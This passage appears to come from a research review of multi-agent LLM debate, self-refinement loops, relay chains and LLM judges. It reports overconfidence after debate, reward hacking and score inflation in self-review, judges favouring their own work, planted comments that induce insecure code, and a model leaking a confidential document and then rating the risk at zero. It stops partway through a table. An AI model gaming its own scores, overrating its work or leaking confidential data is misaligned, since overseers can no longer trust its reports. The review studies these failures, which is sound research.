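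Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models using results from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models, but being from the same company raised it by only about two percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On a much smaller sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models share confident errors, but the result was not statistically significant.

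In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, three Qwen agents were unanimous on 99.3% of questions after twelve turns of debate, compared with 83.6% when they reconsidered alone. Unanimous answers were right about 86% of the time after debate and 89% after separate reflection. That difference in accuracy is small, but debate hid nearly all the disagreement that separate reflection would have left visible.

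### Calibration after group discussion

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that measured confidence in a larger set of cooperative debates. It analysed 7,300 runs by teams of three to seven agents on tasks such as medical questions, finance and coding. The agents were open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Stated confidence rose by 5.5 points in debates that ended correctly and by 10.5 points in those that ended incorrectly. By the last round, it averaged 93.1% in the correct debates and 89.3% in the incorrect ones.

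Confidence rose more in failed debates partly because it started lower than in successful ones, leaving more room to rise. The final levels are more troubling, because agents finished about 90% sure on average although only 51% of the runs ended correctly. If the averages cover the same debates, the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect debates also shrank, from about nine points to four.

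Agreement before discussion was a better sign of a correct answer. When the agents reached consensus in the first round, before reading each other's answers, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% when the debate continued. Easy questions probably explain much of this difference, since agents settle them quickly.

Pitre and colleagues don't compare this rise with what happens when agents revise alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) does, for three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ten copies of the same model answered hard maths problems or academic questions, then revised their answers twice. Depending on the condition, they read their peers' answers, reconsidered alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems.

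In all six combinations of model and test, average confidence after debate was within two points of average confidence after reconsidering alone. In five of the six, agents that had read about unrelated problems were more confident than the debaters. Agreement with peers therefore seems to have added little confidence. But confidence had little room to rise, because at least 78% of each model's first-round scores were already at the maximum of 100.

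Debate made confidence less informative about whether an answer was right. In all six comparisons, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after solitary revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the academic questions, the gap was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after solitary revision. The most extreme overconfidence came from Ministral-3-8B, which reported 98.1% confidence after debating maths problems but was right 14.4% of the time.

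Results like these are a problem for systems that give more weight to confident agents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such system, ReConcile, which adjusts models' stated confidence to account for their different scales before using it to weight their votes. This adjustment can't help much if a model gives nearly the same confidence score to right and wrong answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses reinforcement learning to train agents to state calibrated confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use their peers' scores when revising their answers.

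A model that only reads a debate can also become overconfident. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two statements was correct. In one condition, the confidence of Qwen judges that kept a wrong answer rose from 93.2% to 98.3% after the debate. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Under one set of instructions, Gemma judges were right 77.0% of the time before reading a debate. Afterwards, they were right 94.8% of the time if the case for the correct statement came first, and 29.3% if it came second.

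Forecasting studies are more encouraging. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared forecasts before and after deliberation in four set-ups. The models were reasonably well calibrated to begin with, and deliberation neither consistently improved their calibration nor harmed it.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a clear improvement with three newer small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to reach a consensus. One task was to forecast 44 outcomes of the 2026 football World Cup before they happened. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score most.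 A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The groups' agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. They were statistically indistinguishable from prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, even though the models had no access to recent news. Discussion also improved Brier scores when the models judged conference papers and when they looked for sabotage in records of another agent's work. The sabotage scores covered only records that contained sabotage, so becoming more suspicious of every record would have improved them, but the groups did not become noticeably more suspicious of harmless records.

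These results show that discussion can make probabilities more accurate, but they don't show that calibration itself improved, because a Brier score also measures the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. One possible reason these results differ from those of the multiple-choice studies is that the probability or rating was part of the answer under discussion, so the models had to negotiate it. The agents that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested each stated a confidence alongside their own answer and never had to agree on a number.

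The mix of models mattered too. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of one model, on the paper reviews and on estimates of the number of disks in a jar. Discussion among copies was no more accurate than averaging their separate answers, as we would expect if copies mostly share the same errors. In three of the four tasks, mixed groups were less accurate than their best member answering independently, though the best model varied from task to task.

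## Rewriting loops and relay chains: does the score outrun the quality?

Researchers can test for inflation more directly in rewriting loops than in debates, because the model scores each draft and they can compare each score with an independent measure of quality. Relay chains have no reviewer, but they show how a text changes as it passes through many model calls.

### How the loop works

The founding result on inflation in rewriting loops comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. In their version of self-refinement, one model does everything:

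1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The model lists the errors in the draft, and the list determines a score.
3. The model rewrites the draft using its own feedback.
4. The model scores the rewrite. If the score is higher than the old one, the rewrite replaces the draft. Otherwise, the loop keeps the old draft.

The loop then repeats from step 2 for up to ten rounds. The model sees only the latest draft or feedback at each step, so a growing record of earlier praise can't explain any rise in its scores.

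Because of step 4, the recorded score can never fall. It rises whenever the model happens to rate a rewrite higher, so a rising score doesn't show that the work is improving.

### Six models, three tasks

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all from 2024 or earlier. The main task was to translate 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. They chose languages with relatively little training data because models already translated languages such as Chinese well, which left little to improve.

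The model marked errors in each translation, losing 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The researchers measured what they call self-bias:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of outputs, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the model's expected score for output i, and θᵢ is that output's true quality. The bias is the average inflation over all the outputs. For example, if a model scores three translations −2, −5 and 0, and their true scores are −10, −8 and −10, the inflation is 8, 3 and 10, and the bias is 7.

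Human ratings of every translation would have cost too much, so Xu and colleagues mostly estimated quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version. They converted its scores to the 25-point scale using about 28,000 translations that had both BLEURT and human scores. By this measure, GPT-4's and Gemini's inflation grew in all four languages, because the scores they gave their own translations rose while the translations did not improve. Gemini scored its Javanese translations too low at first and too high in later rounds.

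To check this, a graduate student rated translations from Yoruba before the first rewrite and after the tenth.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Reported inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |

This is escalation, since inflation rose while quality stayed roughly the same. The check was small, with one annotator and samples of 50 examples. An unusually strict annotator would make the inflation look too large at both stages, but that alone would not make it grow. Gemini's first inflation figure is reported as 9.62, but its scores give about 8.4. If the scores are right, its inflation grew slightly more than reported.

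By the tenth round, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, so inflation could hardly rise further. GPT-3.5-Turbo started close to that limit, so its problem was mainly constant leniency. Inflation grew much more clearly in GPT-4 and Gemini.

### The Yoruba mice

One of the sentences is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation was "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". It turned the animals' age into a count, changed mice to rats and reversed the change in their health. Both the human and GPT-4 gave this translation a score of −11.

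| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| First rewrite | −12 | −10 | 2 |
| Second rewrite | −11 | 0 | 11 |

GPT-4 described the rats as "healthy" in the first rewrite and "non-diabetic" in the second. It also changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated". None of these changes fixed the main errors, but GPT-4 gave the second rewrite a perfect score.

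Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to UniEval, a program that rates several aspects of a text separately, but their overall quality did not improve. Perhaps the models rated translations as more accurate when the English was only smoother. In a related test, the researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations by a different system. Quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements. GPT-4 and Gemini had rated the original translations too low, so whether they overrate a text seems to depend partly on its style.

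### Tasks with exact answers

The other two tasks don't depend on human judgement or on BLEURT. In one, the model had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and a program checked whether every word appeared. GPT-4 succeeded on about 40% of first attempts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 2%.

Rewriting did help here. GPT-3.5-Turbo's real success rate reached about 20% by the fifth round, but its assessment of its own work improved much faster. After that, neither its real success rate nor GPT-4's improved much. In the other task, solving maths problems with known answers, the models' inflation also grew over the rounds. Escalation can therefore occur in a loop even when the work is getting better, if the score rises faster than the quality.

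### Larger models and outside feedback

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on the Yoruba translations, the first being a larger model. Inflation kept growing in later rounds with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 models, but levelled off after about the fifth round with the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model still overrated its work.

The second was accurate feedback from outside. A program called InstructScore compared each translation with the reference and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini all produced steadily better translations over five rounds, and InstructScore's ratings were less inflated than the models' own.

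With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1, and the final version described four-month-old mice that had recovered from diabetes. GPT-4 could therefore translate the sentence nearly correctly, but hadn't found its mistakes on its own. But InstructScore was given the correct translation, which a separate evaluator in an ordinary pipeline usually doesn't have. The experiment shows that accurate feedback helps, but not that a second model would provide it.

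### Inflation from keeping the best score

Scores can also rise without flattery or a model's preference for its own work. Suppose every version of a draft is equally good, and the reviewer's score is the true quality plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. If the loop keeps the version with the highest score, it tends to keep one that the reviewer has overrated.

The table below is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

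| Versions scored | Average inflation of the kept score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 11 | 1.59σ |

A first draft and ten rewrites make eleven versions. If σ is 2 points, the kept score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, even though the reviewer is unbiased and its standard never changes. The inflation comes from the rule for choosing drafts. Researchers who keep revising a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a high score could be misled in the same way.

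GPT-4's inflation rose by about 6.5 points in the human check. Random errors alone could produce that rise if σ were about 4 points (6.5 ÷ 1.59), which is possible on a scale where one major error lowers the score by 5 points. To say how much of the rise random errors explain, we would need to know how much GPT-4's score for the same translation varies between calls.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues gives direct evidence that selection matters. Without any feedback or rewriting, three open models produced between 1 and 32 translations of each Yoruba sentence, scored them all and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 32, inflation rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral, and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE, although Mixtral's fell to 10.1 with four candidates before rising again.

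A model might consistently overrate fluent translations rather than make random scoring errors, in which case a larger pool gives it more chances to find a fluent but inaccurate one. Scoring the kept version again in a fresh call would help to distinguish this bias from random error, since the new score will tend to be lower if the error was random. A consistent bias will keep the score high, so only a different measure of quality will reveal it.

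Scores also became inflated in a variation on the maths task that involved no self-criticism. The model solved each problem ten more times and took the most common answer. The current solution scored 1 if it matched that answer; otherwise it scored 0 and the common answer replaced it. The gap between these scores and actual correctness grew over the rounds, probably because once the common answer is in place, the next vote will usually confirm it, whether or not it is right.

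Keeping the best-scored draft can still be worthwhile. If the true quality of drafts varies as much as the scoring error does, the best-scored of three is on average about 0.6σ better than a typical draft, and its score is about 0.6σ too high. The gain in quality depends on how well the model can tell its good drafts from its bad ones.

### Models that score their rewrites lower

The main contrary evidence comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They reran five tasks from the 2023 paper that introduced Self-Refine, the best-known self-refinement method, and had the model score each of its own refinements. When the task was to invent an acronym or reply in a conversation, the model often scored its refinements lower than the earlier versions.

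When asked to choose between a refinement and the version before it, models picked the refinement 46.5% of the time for acronyms and 58.7% for reversing the sentiment of a text. The other three tasks fell in between. These rates are close to the 50% expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always judge their work to be better as they revise it.

But Jiang and colleagues' result is compatible with the rising scores in *Pride and Prejudice*. They looked at every refinement, whereas Xu and colleagues' loop discarded those with lower scores. If a model prefers each rewrite about half the time, the score in a loop that keeps only the preferred ones will still rise and never fall. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that selection deserves at least as much attention as flattery.

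Jiang and colleagues also looked at why task performance had seemed to improve. In the sentiment task, the rewrites became more and more positive. In a code readability task, the variable names got longer. When models had to include given words in a text, they often ignored the feedback and extended the previous sentence, which could raise but not lower a score based on how many of the words appeared.

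Their main experiment tested whether models can recognise their own better answers. A model gave several answers to the same question and then picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared its pick with an answer chosen at random from the same set. The tests covered school maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions.

In more than 50 comparisons across 14 models, the model's pick was significantly better than a random one in only two. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on maths rose from 93.6% with random picks to 94.3% with its own. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on trivia fell from 37.1% to 20.2%, so it would have done better picking at random. Stronger models tended to choose slightly better. If newer models are much better still at choosing, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version should now give more real improvement and less inflation.

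### When the writer and reviewer share a history

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* started with 23 personal essays from college applications. Each essay went through five rounds of feedback and rewriting, with GPT-3.5 as both reviewer and writer in one set of trials and GPT-4 in another. Every new version replaced the previous one whatever its score, so selection can't explain the results.

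The human check was more thorough than in *Pride and Prejudice*. Twenty-three annotators with humanities backgrounds rated the essays from 1 to 10. Three annotators graded each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. The researchers also had a fresh instance of the model score each essay without the conversation that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the reviewer in the loop scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did, and the human scores fell in the last round. The fresh reviewer's scores stayed close to the human ones, so something about taking part in the exchange made the reviewer in the loop more generous, and the essays had not simply become more appealing to GPT-3.5.

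The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the humans thought its later essays were improving. For GPT-3.5, the gap also depended on the criterion. Human and model scores for grammar and punctuation both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds, while the model's stayed higher.

The researchers also varied how many previous rounds the writer and reviewer could see. When both saw one, the reviewer's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both instances to misread the rubric in the same way. That hypothesis is reasonable, but with only 23 starting essays, the lack of a significant gap isn't strong evidence that unequal contexts prevent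 inflation.

Earlier scores can also make reviewers harsher. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most models scored a text lower when the prompt included a low earlier score. The exact number seemed to matter little. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.36 with an earlier score, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. Across all eight models, the average fall was 0.28 points for creative writing but only 0.05 for code review.

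Showing a reviewer an earlier verdict can also preserve that verdict's mistakes. In another experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that an older model had put in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message and the task, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. A reviewer that can see past verdicts may therefore repeat undeserved approvals as well as undeserved rejections.

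### Newer models

Later studies mostly test whether rewriting improves the work, and provide less evidence about inflation. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria for each problem. The models had up to five attempts and could stop earlier.

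Without feedback, the models barely improved, though they still had many errors left to fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and ended at 31.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made clearer gains on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to a set of competition maths problems outside the benchmark.

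The results were very different when the researchers told the models which criteria they had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4% by the fifth attempt. The feedback gave away much of the marking scheme, which partly explains the gain. But the result, like the Yoruba experiment, suggests that models have more trouble finding their errors than fixing them.

*RefineBench* therefore confirms half of the earlier finding, since the quality of 2025 models' answers often stayed flat when a model revised alone. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the models to score their own answers, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have rated their revised answers higher. Much stronger models have also come out since.

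*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) looked at confidence instead. It put a Llama model and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs through repeated rounds of self-improvement, using both prompting and further training. The DeepSeek-trained version was badly calibrated throughout. With one prompting method, it was most overconfident on answers it gave 20% to 30% confidence, and this overconfidence had grown by the fifth round. The study concludes that repeated self-improvement can create or increase overconfidence, though its clearest example of growth covers a narrow range of confidence in one model.

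Recent surveys don't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' feedback on their own work as biased and inconsistent, and still cites Xu and colleagues for the claim that this bias grows. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. More rounds of self-criticism won't supply knowledge that the model lacks. However, the strongest direct measurements of growing score inflation are still on models from 2024 or earlier.

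### Relay chains: does the tone become more positive?

A relay chain has no reviewer to please, so if a text becomes more positive along the chain, the change must come from the instructions and the models' writing habits.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Depending on the chain, each instance had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. They ran every combination five times.

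They measured positivity with a program that looks up how positive or negative each word is and gives the text a score from −1 to 1. To see whether chains moved towards a particular level, they fitted a straight line:

final positivity = I + s × initial positivity

Here I and s are numbers estimated from the data. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process will bring any text closer to I ÷ (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after one chain of 50 steps and 0.34 after a second.

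Positivity mostly stayed the same when models were told to rephrase a text. It changed more when they took inspiration from the text or continued it, and the attractors were significantly more positive than for rephrasing. With both Llama 3 models, however, the texts split into two groups with different levels of positivity. A straight line describes that result poorly, because the estimated attractor may lie between the groups, where few texts end up.

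Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, changed much more consistently, quickly falling to nearly zero. Its attractors were stronger than those for positivity, length or reading difficulty. For all these properties, open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than strict ones.

The researchers also compared two models with and without instruction tuning. The tuning made no large difference to the final level of positivity. This is slight evidence against the idea that training on human approval explains the drift, although the researchers compared only two models.

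These results suggest that the instruction matters when a pipeline passes a review along. A model that has to restate a critical review may preserve its tone, while one with more freedom may soften it. None of the texts were reviews, however, so an experiment with actual reviews would be needed to confirm this. The results also don't show that praise grows, because a story can become more cheerful without praising anyone, and scoring individual words doesn't distinguish cheerfulness from praise.

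### Relay chains: do the facts survive?

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether texts stayed accurate, which Perez and colleagues did not do. It tested three small open models. In most of the chains, models translated a text from English into another language and back, 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked how many of the individual claims in each version matched the original.

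One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it was about a bus that was fined. After 100 times, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Each version reads like a plausible news item, so a reviewer who saw only the last one would have little reason to doubt it.

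Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest when it was Thai. In chains that passed through several languages, under 8% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds.

Using more than one model didn't reliably help. With French, a chain that mixed Llama and Mistral distorted the text more than either model did alone. With Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 English articles, the chain with all three models lost the most accuracy. A later model in a chain receives only the previous model's output, so it can't restore a fact that an earlier model removed.

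A stricter prompt, with instructions not to add, leave out or change any details, reduced the damage. So did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed steady.

Mohamed and colleagues did not measure positivity or confidence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, stated certainty rose as models paraphrased their own output, so a chain might make claims sound more certain as they become less accurate. But the two studies used different models and texts, and showing that this happens would require an experiment that tracks certainty and accuracy in the same chain.

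### Criticism of the chain experiments

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use groups of language models to simulate social behaviour, names the experiment by Perez and colleagues as an example of a common flaw. The agents in a relay chain have no lasting memory and only transform the text in front of them, whereas people who spread a rumour interpret it, combine it with what they already believe and later retell it from memory.

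This is a serious objection to using the chains as evidence about people, which is the audit's main concern. It matters less for review pipelines, because many of them pass text to a fresh instance with no memory. It would matter more for a pipeline whose agents keep notes or see earlier drafts, because those agents might notice that a fact had been dropped.

The audit also reran five published experiments, including another team's telephone game, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". In the rerun without that instruction, the message lost its original meaning significantly faster. The results weren't significantly different from those of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), though this doesn't prove that the two conditions had the same effect.

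This fits the other chain experiments, in which looser instructions also led to more change. The rate of drift in any one study therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model. The rerun changed only the instruction, so it doesn't show whether agents with a memory would distort a message more or less.

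## Scoring experiments: are models lenient towards their own work and each other's?

In the loops that Xu and colleagues ran, models overrated their own translations, but they might have overrated another model's translations just as much. Scoring experiments vary who wrote the work, or what the judge can tell about its author, and compare the scores. They collect scores at one point rather than over successive drafts, so they can show leniency but not escalation.

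### Early findings

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that LLM judges favour their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether this happens because models recognise their own work. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to compare its summaries with those by people and other models and say which was better or, in a separate task, which it had written.

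GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 recognised its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. The researchers had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but the models' preferences contradicted each other. If, for example, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to Llama's 70% of the time, and Llama prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, at least one of them favours its own too often. By the same logic, the debaters' bets on their own victory were overconfident.

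Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with people's, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own replies but only 42.5% of the votes for the other model's. However, only 278 of the 2,238 votes went against GPT-4, and some of those may have come from people with unusual tastes, in which case GPT-4 was not always wrong to disagree.

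Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a different explanation for self-preference, which is that models favour text they find predictable, including their own. They measured this with perplexity, or how surprising a model finds a text. Of six open models, four favoured predictable text more strongly than people did, and most did so whether or not they had written it. If this is the cause, having a separate copy of the same model review the text won't remove the bias, because both copies find the same text predictable. The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

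### Better work or a biased judge?

A model may prefer its own work because it is biased or because the work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks with known answers. Self-preference is legitimate if the judge's own answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

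When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the best Qwen and Llama judges were correct more than 95% of the times they chose their own. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time.

Even this does not prove that the judge favours itself, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to tell which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the extra 5 percentage points are self-preference.

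Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. On factual questions, however, seven of eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. The remaining gap for Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points, though this is based on only 50 questions.

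Newer models can also favour their own work when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether answers met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. Among answers that failed the software tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own 1.8 times as often as those from unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often.

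GPT-5's ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, because its verdicts on these tests were 97% accurate and the ratio compares two kinds of rare error. The tests that GPT-5's code fails may also be unusually hard to judge. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 does not include that control. On the simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

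Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use other models to estimate quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three, including GPT-4o-mini. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of replies that were about equally good. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own reply both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. From this they subtracted how often the model chose a given reply when neither was its own.

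Eight of the 20 models favoured their own work, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The average bias was less than 2 percentage points because large biases in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

One weakness is that the baseline does not show how much other judges like LongCat's replies. If LongCat writes in a style that GPT-5 and Gemini undervalue but most other models like, it will seem to favour itself when it only shares those models' taste.

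### The same patch in a fresh context and in the model's own turn

Showing a judge the same work in different ways avoids the problem of comparing the quality of different work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main coding experiment, a model wrote a patch (a set of changes to existing code) to fix a real problem in a software project, then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests established whether the patch worked.

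The ratings came from three arrangements:

- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in a user message, with no sign that the model had written it.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

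When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. The chance of ranking a broken patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC. It fell mostly because GPT-5 overrated the broken patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch, while its ratings of working patches rose less.

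When the researchers put GPT-5's patches into Claude Sonnet 4's earlier turn, as if Claude had written them, Claude's AUROC was still 0.99, so the position of the patch was not enough to cause the bias. Across models, the bias was strongest when a model rated something it had really written. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on other models' code could therefore miss the bias.

Other tasks gave similar results, though not for every model. In one task, the researchers planted comments in a project's files that induced models to write insecure code. Under one arrangement, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Letting Claude Sonnet 4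 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model who had written the work made little difference. Khullar and colleagues tested this on the insecure patches, still in a fresh context, by telling the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale.

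These were short tasks with simple prompts. The study does not cover long conversations in which a model writes, reviews and rewrites many times.

### Judging work that has no writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting or style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. No selection contained a model's own wording, but the models' preferences differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

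The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

To separate self-preference from quality, Chae and colleagues statistically controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. A self-preference of 0.18 points remained, but it fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. They also found no significant average effect when they kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary between them. The bias varied considerably, so some judges may favour their own selections while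 others do the reverse, as Yang, Hu and colleagues found.

For the second experiment, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge that the judge had scored almost equally. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other was by another model. The judge scored each selection alone, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

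The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the gap was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29). Who actually wrote the work made no significant difference to the scores. The table shows how far each label moved the judges' average scores from those they gave without labels.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
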